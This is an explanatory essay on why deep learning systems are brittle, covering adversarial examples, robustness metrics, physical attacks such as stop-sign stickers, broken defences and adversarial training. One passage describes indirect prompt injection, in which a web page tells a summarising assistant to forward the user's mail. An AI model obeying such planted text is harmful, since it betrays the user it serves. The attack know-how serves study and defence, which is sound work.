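# Why deep learning systems are brittle, and why robustness is still unsolved

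## What it means for a deep learning system to be brittle

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. Engineers take a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and a huge number of adjustable values, and tune those values until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. Image recognition, speech recognition and the language models behind chatbots all work this way. Such a system is brittle if it does well on familiar inputs but fails abruptly on slightly different ones. It is robust if it keeps behaving correctly over a stated range of changes to the input or the conditions. The range has to be stated because every system fails under some change.

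Research on brittleness took its current form after 2013, when researchers found that they could make an accurate image classifier fail by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) reported in *RobustBench* that more than 3,000 papers had already been written on the problem, but that it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked.

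### How a network learns, and what a test measures

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces the method with the example of detecting a wake word, such as the "Hey Siri" that activates a phone. A microphone takes roughly 44,000 measurements of sound every second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that reliably detects the word from those measurements. But people can easily recognise the word, so they can label recordings. The programmer writes a flexible program whose behaviour depends on many parameters, then uses a learning algorithm to find the parameter values that work best on the labelled recordings.

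Image classifiers work the same way. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, holds colour photographs, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The last layer produces ten scores, which a formula turns into ten probabilities. The weights are the knobs that training adjusts, and a large network has millions of them.

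At the start the weights are random and so are the answers. Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, which researchers call the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The algorithm then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Working backwards from the last layer to the first with the chain rule of calculus yields the whole list in one pass. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

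new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The algorithm repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of photographs, which lowers the average loss on the training photographs. The loss does not measure how the network handles pictures that differ slightly from those photographs, or how it arrives at its answers.

A network could do well on its training photographs by memorising them, so researchers keep some back for testing. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test photographs it classifies correctly. If a network is right about 95% of the time, 10,000 photographs are enough to estimate its average accuracy on new photographs from the same source to within a few tenths of a percentage point. But a network with 95% clean accuracy could still do very badly on photographs from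 other sources, and every photograph it classifies correctly could have a slightly altered version that it gets wrong.

More random testing may still miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure, so a tester can hardly tell that system from one that never fails. Someone who searches for the failure relies less on luck.

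### Measuring the worst case

To measure the worst case, researchers first fix the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. They commonly measure the size of a change in one of two ways.

One common measure of how much an attacker has altered an image is the largest change to any single value in it, called the ℓ∞ norm. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker raise or lower all 3,072 values in an image by up to about 3% of the brightness range each. Another measure is the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its usual limit is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one value by half the brightness range, or every value by a little over 2/255. Changing every value by 8/255 would give an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, so the two limits describe attackers of rather different strength.

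Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network gets right under every change within the budget. In symbols, write f(x) for the network's answer on image x, y for the correct label, δ for the change and ε for the budget. The image counts as a success only if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

When ε is zero, this measure equals clean accuracy. Researchers choose the budgets so that no permitted change should alter the correct label, so any failure can be attributed to the network.

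Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it by running strong attacks. Most of these attacks compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, instead of the weights, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. An image counts as safe if every attack fails on it. A better attack might still succeed, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters the network's answer, give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues warn that it is often well below the true figure.

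The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because a security claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Attackers have different goals. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and has no interest in making the detector flag harmless programs as malicious. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Researchers call an attack with full access to the model "white-box" and one without it "black-box".

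One network is enough to show the gap between the average and the worst case. The rankings by Croce and colleagues include an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a WideResNet-28-10 trained without regard to attackers. It scores 94.78% on unaltered test photographs and 0.0% under attack with a budget of 8/255. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from these two scores in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where they set out to explain the weakness geometrically. The network also scores 0.0% with the Euclidean budget of 0.5. The attacks came from AutoAttack, which runs four methods in a fixed order and tries each one only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

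So for practically every photograph that this network classifies correctly, there is another that looks nearly identical to a person but that the network gets wrong. The test set contains none of these near-copies. The same thing happens with larger pictures. On ImageNet, a collection of ordinary-sized photographs in a thousand classes, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 falls from 76.52% to 0.0% with half the perturbation budget, 4/255.

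Networks trained to resist attacks score well above zero when attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks. The most robust on CIFAR-10 scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, so after more than a decade of work it still fails on about a quarter of small photographs under attack. Its clean accuracy is also about six points below the 99.5% that the best ordinary networks reach.

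Real attackers do not confine themselves to changes within 3% of the brightness range. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this and call such threat models highly limited, but they defend them because a system that fails against such tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. This argument is hard to fault for deliberate attacks, but it is much weaker for unintended failures.

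### Altered inputs, changed conditions, hostile instructions

An adversarial example is an input, such as a picture or a recording, that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a person still sees or hears the right answer. A system can also fail without an attacker, for example when the camera is a different make, snow covers the road, or a hospital uses a different scanner from the one that supplied the training images. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes failures without an adversary, which suggests that the two problems are quite different.

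The measurements differ too. Under changed conditions, the natural measure is still average accuracy, but on different data. Croce and colleagues rank networks on "common corruptions", artificial versions of the damage images suffer in ordinary life, by their accuracy averaged over types and severities. The WideResNet that scores zero under attack scores 73.46% here, a loss of 21 points, which is serious for a product but far from a total collapse. The ordinary ImageNet network does worse, dropping from 76.52% to 38.12%.

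Training a network to resist attacks does not reliably protect it against corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the most attack-resistant network in the 2021 rankings scored 82.82% on corrupted images, nine points above the ordinary network, though it was also larger and had extra training data. On ImageNet, the most attack-resistant network in those rankings scored 38.14% under attack, compared with 0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but it scored lower than the ResNet-50 on corrupted images, 34.60% to 38.12%. Robustness in one of these senses is therefore poor evidence of robustness in the other.

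Hostile instructions are a newer problem, specific to language models. An application's developer writes instructions for the model, and the software joins them to whatever the model has to read, such as a user's message, a web page or an email. The model receives all of it as one run of text. Suppose an assistant has to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. If the assistant forwards the mail, the page's author has carried out a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. They call it indirect when the attacker plants the text in a resource that the model consumes instead of typing it in as a user.

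Little of the framework for adversarial images applies to planted text. Attackers can write as much as they like, so there is no obvious limit ε on the size of the change. The text need not be subtle either, and a human reader might recognise it at once. The system fails by treating the text as a command when it should only read it.

### The charge of brittleness in 2019

Much of the vocabulary of the wider debate comes from *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool* (Heaven, 2019), an article published in *Nature* that October. It opens with an imagined accident in which a self-driving car speeds into a busy junction because four small stickers have made its software misread a stop sign as a speed limit. Researchers had already fooled a real classifier with stickers on a stop sign.

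Heaven's article collected failures beyond image attacks. Adding one or two random pixels to the screen made game-playing systems lose Atari games. A simulated footballer that had learned to score penalties lost the ability when the goalkeeper collapsed on the ground. Other failures involved no tampering. Some of the best classifiers misidentified objects that had been rotated, and in unaltered natural photographs, classifiers labelled a mushroom as a pretzel and a dragonfly as a manhole cover. Heaven's evidence thus includes altered inputs and changed conditions, but not hostile instructions. The closest example is an experiment in which a Google team used adversarial examples to make a network trained for one task carry out another.

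Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, thought these different kinds of failure belonged together. On this view, adversarial examples are only the most striking sign of a general weakness in networks, which perform brilliantly at their task until they meet something unfamiliar and then fail in unpredictable ways. This would mean that failures on altered inputs and failures under changed conditions have a common cause. The rankings above give that claim mixed support, since protection against attackers was associated with better results on corrupted images in one collection and worse results in the other.

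François Chollet, an engineer at Google, went further and told Heaven: "There are no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks." He proposed adding abilities that pattern-matching lacks, mainly by combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer writes its own code. "No fixes" was too strong if read literally, because a rise from 0% to 75% under attack is a partial fix. The claim has held up better as a prediction that networks of this kind would not perform as well in the worst case as they do on average, since the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison still loses 18 points under attack.

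Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies attacks, said that there were many ways to attack a system and that defence was "very, very difficult". The definition of robust accuracy helps to explain the imbalance, since an attacker needs only one δ that works, while a defender has to rule out all of them. Song also complained that deep learning had little theory behind it, which made it hard to work out why something had failed. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's pioneers, said that networks fail because they lack the deep understanding of the world's structure that people use to pick out the features that matter. Song told Heaven that "you just have to try things", and at the time the work on repairs was still mostly trial and error.

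## 2013 to 2018: small changes that fool image classifiers

At the start of 2013, computer vision researchers generally assumed that a network with high accuracy on new photographs would classify two nearly identical photographs the same way. Security researchers had more reason to doubt this, because people were already trying to deceive their programs.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. Spammers responded by disguising the words that raise the total and adding words typical of legitimate mail. Early research on this kind of evasion dealt mainly with linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum like the spam filter's. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended the attack to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, in *Evasion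 attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their program computes how the "malicious" score would change with each input, moves the inputs a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this up to a limit on the total change.

One attack targeted detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Deleting a keyword could corrupt the file, so the attack was only allowed to add them. Against a linear detector, five to ten additions were almost always enough to make a malicious file pass as legitimate. Each added copy of a keyword changes a linear score by the same amount, so the attacker can keep adding whichever keyword helps most. This was usually "/Linearized", which is found mainly in legitimate files.

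An attacker who could not see inside the detector did almost as well. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on only 100 files, labelled with the real detector's answers, and attacked the substitute. Most of the files that evaded the substitute also evaded the real detector.

The neural networks in these tests at first seemed much harder to evade, largely because the attack was weak. Their scores barely changed when most malicious files were altered slightly, so the gradient was close to zero and the program couldn't use it to choose its changes. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that moved each file towards known legitimate ones, the program evaded the networks far more often.

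### The discovery in image networks

A malicious PDF has to keep working, but it does not have to look unchanged. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for changes that a person could hardly see in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a wrong label l chosen in advance, they searched for a change r that makes

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

as small as possible, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The number c sets the balance between them, and the search tries different values of c to find a small change that still produces the wrong label.

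"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) showed that a search for small changes could make every network studied misclassify every image tried. The changes made AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, assign the label "ostrich" to randomly selected photographs that it had originally classified correctly. Across 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was about 0.65% of the brightness range.

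Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. Szegedy and colleagues also tested MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Changes chosen to fool a network, typically about 0.06 per pixel, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Ordinary testing had missed the problem because the harmful changes lie in particular directions, and a random change in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never points along one of them.

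The more surprising result was transfer, in which an example made for one network also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves and trained a network on each. Altered test images made for the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A network with a different layout, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples. So the weakness does not come only from one network's random starting weights or its particular training images. Transfer also makes possible an image version of the substitute attack on PDF detectors.

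Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but that these pockets are scattered so densely that one lies near practically every test image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin illustrated the comparison in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) with a rule for telling positive numbers from negative ones that is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the rule passes any random test, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin point out that the comparison does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

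Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, and the constant for a chain of layers is at most the product of the separate constants. The bounds for AlexNet's eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. That is too large to rule out a tiny change to an image having a large effect, as a small product would have. It doesn't prove that such changes exist, because no real input need trigger the maximum in every layer at once.

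### Confident answers to meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune looked for any image that a network would label confidently, without starting from a photograph. Their program altered images at random for thousands of rounds, keeping an altered version whenever the network gave it higher confidence for some class than it had given any earlier image.

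On MNIST, the program needed fewer than 50 rounds to find images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like digits. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. When the program changed pixels independently, producing images like television static, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the thousand classes reached 99%. For images built from regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for natural photographs. Some of these patterns contained a fragment of the labelled object. The "baseball" image, for instance, had red stitching on a white background, but nobody would have recognized it as a baseball without the label.

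These fooling images differ from adversarial examples, which a person can still label correctly. Nguyen and colleagues thought classifiers were fooled because they learn boundaries between classes and need not learn what the members of a class look like. A classifier can therefore assign a confident label to a vast region of possible images that contains no training examples.

The obvious remedy was to add the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own. On MNIST this failed even after 15 rounds of retraining, because the program found new fooling images each time. On ImageNet a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same pattern generator into the fooling class, so it had at least partly learned to detect the generator's style.

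### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, rather than too irregular. This account was simpler than the idea that adversarial examples sit in scattered pockets, which makes it hard to explain why networks with different architectures and training images so often fail on the same ones.

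Take a linear classifier with n inputs. Its score for an image x is w·x, the sum of every input multiplied by its weight. If an attacker adds a change η, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose no single value may change by more than ε. The attacker can raise the score the most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight, so η = ε sign(w). Each change then adds ε times the size of that input's weight to the score. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

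A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and let the budget be 8/255, or about 0.031. A change aligned with the weights moves the score by

3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031 ≈ 1.93.

Now suppose that each value goes up or down by the full 8/255 at random. About half the effects raise the score and half lower it, and they mostly cancel out. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score moves by about

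√3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031 ≈ 0.035.

Both changes alter every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, but the aligned one shifts the score about 55 times as much. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 1 gives the right class a 73% probability. The aligned change can cut this to 28%, while the random one typically leaves it between 72% and 74%.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers deliberately build them from parts that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. If so, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can play the part of the weights, and an attacker can use

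η = ε sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation and one step, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had needed a long search. In practice, the software also clips any value that the step pushes outside the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

On MNIST, when the one-step attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. These changes are large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are nearly black and white. The attack was also fast enough to generate altered images throughout training, which is the basis of adversarial training.

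The linear account explains transfer fairly well. An attack works if it points roughly along the gradient and is large enough, so adversarial examples fill broad regions. Networks that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights, so changes in similar directions should fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving examples made for a deep network to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a strongly non-linear model, which responds only near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. This fits the theory, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it did not account for every shared mistake.

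The same reasoning applies to fooling images. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so nonsense inputs should easily produce confident answers. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to an MNIST network and counted any answer with more than 50% confidence as an error. The network made errors on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The strongly non-linear model made none, but models of that kind generalise poorly.

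### Why linearity is not enough

Tanay and Griffin objected that the effect of the change, w·η, should be compared with the original score, w·x. Both grow with the number of pixels, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. Their ratio stays constant, so a larger image should be no easier to attack.

Tanay and Griffin checked this by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first at the original 28 × 28 pixels and then at 200 × 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by more than 50. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the test digits took a change with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, this is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not helped the attacker. The changes were plainly visible and looked rather like an average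 3 minus an average 7, whereas changes to ImageNet photographs look like meaningless fine-grained noise.

They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and add up the pixels in the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary between the classes, and a person couldn't classify that image either. Changing each pixel by 8/255 covers only about 6% of that distance, even though the image has more than three times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 photograph.

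The objection does not affect the comparison between aligned and random changes, which is arithmetic. But the linear argument is not enough to predict whether a shift of 1.93 will change the answer. That depends on how far the score is from the boundary, and therefore on what the classifier has learned.

Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation for why a classifier's boundary can lie so close to real images. Real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate two classes perfectly along this sheet and still be tilted so close to it that a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the images hardly vary barely reduces accuracy, so the test score doesn't reveal the tilt. In their experiments, stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting its training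 data too closely, reduced the tilt and increased the size of the change needed to fool the classifier. Their mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, so it suggests an explanation for deep networks but doesn't prove it.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the assumption that a network is linear around each image. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and the paper describes a way to find exactly where the joins are along a line. An image and its one-step adversarial version lay on different pieces, and there were more joins in the attack direction than in a random one. This refutes the strict form of the linear explanation. A looser form could survive, because a function can have many joins and still bend very little overall. The success of the one-step attack suggests that the gradient at the starting point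 is at least a useful guide to what happens further along.

### Glasses, a turtle and a stop sign

All of these attacks altered the numbers in an image file. In the physical world, a camera adds noise, and the light, distance and angle keep changing, so tiny alterations might disappear. *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), a study of face recognition by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, measured part of this problem. Its invisible changes to a face altered a pixel by 1.7 brightness levels on average, but printing and scanning them introduced an average error of 22.9 levels.

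They therefore stopped trying to make the changes invisible and printed coloured patterns on glasses frames, which covered about 6% of the image and cost $0.22 to print. They optimised each pattern over many photographs of the wearer so that it would still work when the wearer moved slightly, and they penalised sharp contrasts and colours that the printer could not reproduce. Three of the researchers then wore the glasses to test them against two face-recognition networks, one trained on ten people and the other on 143. They avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of the images, although one of them needed larger frames against the network trained on ten people.

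Passing for a particular person was less reliable. One author, a 41-year-old man, passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of images, but two of the six impersonations worked only about one time in six. When Sharif and colleagues required the network to be at least 85% confident, as a real access system might, his success rate as Jovovich fell to 48%. The conditions also favoured the attacker. Sharif and colleagues took the photographs in a room without outside windows, the wearers stood at a fixed distance and kept a neutral expression, and the attack used full knowledge of the networks.

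Whether such attacks could survive a change of viewpoint was still in dispute. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts how one team fooled a classifier with printed images in 2016, and how another team soon replied that this did not easily work under realistic conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues answered the objection in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) by including the viewpoint in the calculation. Instead of raising the probability of the wrong class for a single picture, their program raises its average over many random distances, angles, lighting conditions and camera errors:

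average over t of [log P(wrong class | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x)].

Here x is the object's original surface pattern, x′ is the altered one, and t turns a pattern into a picture of the object from a random viewpoint. The second term penalizes large alterations, and λ sets how strongly.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (2018) describes a 3D-printed turtle designed to make an ImageNet classifier label it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in two. A baseball designed to be labelled as an espresso was classified that way in 59% of its photographs and correctly in 10%. The same objects without the altered surface were classified correctly every time. Changing the viewpoint is therefore not enough to prevent such an attack, at least when the attacker knows the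 classifier and controls the object's whole surface.

In the best-known demonstration, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested with a stationary camera. They then drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles an hour, filming with a smartphone. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames, while the classifier recognised a stop sign without stickers in every frame.

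These experiments showed that physical attacks on classifiers were possible, but not that the stickers would have fooled a car on the road. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, knew its weights and trained it on only 17 kinds of sign. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random crops, the share of images labelled "Speed Limit 45" fell to 70%, though the classifier misclassified 90% of the images overall. A car must first find the sign in a whole scene, using a different kind of network called an object detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* reports that another team tried the stop-sign attack on leading detectors and failed to fool them. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

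### How much the attacker has to hide

All of these objects looked altered. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to resemble graffiti, expecting people to notice them but think nothing of them. Why, then, did so much research limit attackers to changes that nobody could see?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that security research on a set of attack rules should include at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules would apply. Such a situation is hard to find for the limit of 8/255 per pixel. A spammer has to keep the message readable, and a malware author has to keep the program working, but neither needs the altered version to look the same as the original. A vandal who wants drivers or cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down.

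The main reply, from Carlini and colleagues, is that small changes are a minimal test and don't have to describe a real attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a reason for such a test that doesn't involve an attacker. An ordinary digital image stores each value in steps of 1/255 and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not change its answer because of differences smaller than that.

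The reply justifies using the test to expose a fault, but a good result is much less informative. The stickers on the stop sign changed a small part of the image by far more than 8/255, so a network could have perfect robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 and still classify the sign as a speed limit sign.

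## 2014 to 2020: defences, how they were broken and what survived

Most of the defences against adversarial examples that researchers examined closely in this period failed. In 2014 it was reasonable to hope that a change in training would solve the problem, and Goodfellow and colleagues had begun to train networks on images altered by their one-step attack. Late in 2015 a different method seemed to stop attacks almost completely, but it failed within a year. The main defence that survived was a stronger version of training on altered images, which needed much more computation.

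### Defensive distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used it to train a second network the same size as the first, hoping that its output would change less when the pixels changed. The defence seemed to work, reducing an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

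The method alters the formula that turns a network's scores z into probabilities. The probability of class i becomes

exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ (sum over all classes j of exp(zⱼ / T)).

T is called the temperature. Ordinary networks use T = 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. The engineer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. A second network then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The second network runs at T = 1 when it is deployed.

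Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, found that defensive distillation mostly just made the attacker's gradient calculation fail. Training at T = 100 divides every score by 100, so the second network learns scores about 100 times as large to compensate. Suppose an ordinary network scores "cat" 5 points above "dog", which gives "dog" a probability of about 0.7%. If the lead grows to 500 points, that probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Papernot and colleagues had measured gradients shrinking by up to a factor of 10³⁰ and taken this as a sign of a smoother network. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so it cannot move the boundary between two classes.

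Carlini and Wagner easily fixed this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) by shrinking the scores again before calculating the probabilities and making two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack produced the wrong label of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST images. A month later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger attacks that work on the scores directly and succeeded on every image. Distillation did make attacks slightly harder, since the average Euclidean change needed on CIFAR-10 was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary network.

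### Hidden gradients

The neural networks in the 2013 tests on malicious PDF files had looked strong for much the same reason. By 2018 the problem was common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers just accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. Their designers claimed that the defences would withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

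One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the value usually leaves all ten digits unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack runs the defended network normally to get its answer, but replaces the encoding with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

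Another defence resized each image and padded its edges at random, so a gradient calculated for one layout was of little use for the next. Its designers had called an attack on a large number of layouts "computationally impossible". Athalye had already overcome a similar problem when making the 3D-printed turtle, by averaging over random viewpoints, and averaging over random layouts broke this defence.

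PixelDefend used a model of what ordinary pictures look like to clean every image before classifying it. The cleaning takes so many steps that a gradient calculated through all of them tends to shrink to nothing or explode. But a cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attack leaves the cleaning out when it calculates the gradient.

The table compares the accuracy under attack that each defence's designers reported with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured. All the attacks had a budget of about 8/255. The ImageNet figures count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

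| Defence | Images | Designers' figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone did. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network did not learn to resist a stronger one.

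Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that a one-step attack beats a repeated one, and another is that an attacker who cannot see the network beats one who can. A third is that an attack still fails on some images when it may change them without limit, since it could then replace each image with a picture of something else. Other researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argued against this, because the five signs do not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had said so when they published the list.

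### Adversarial training, step by step

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for two of the nine defences, and both were forms of adversarial training. The stronger one came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training lowers the average loss. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights θ that make the average worst-case loss small:

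minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging change δ within the budget ε. The minimum outside is the engineer's. Training alternates between the two:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around a training photograph.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
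3. If a value has left the budget, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several times, then update the weights using the altered photograph and its correct label.

The second and third steps together are called projected gradient descent, or PGD. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel with a value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts that pixel at 105 and each step raises it, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

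Each update now takes seven gradient calculations for the pixels and one for the weights, so training needs roughly eight times as much computation. It also needs a larger network, because the boundary between two classes has to avoid a whole box around every photograph instead of a single point. Small MNIST networks trained this way assigned the same digit to every image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers ten times as wide. Even so, the network's accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

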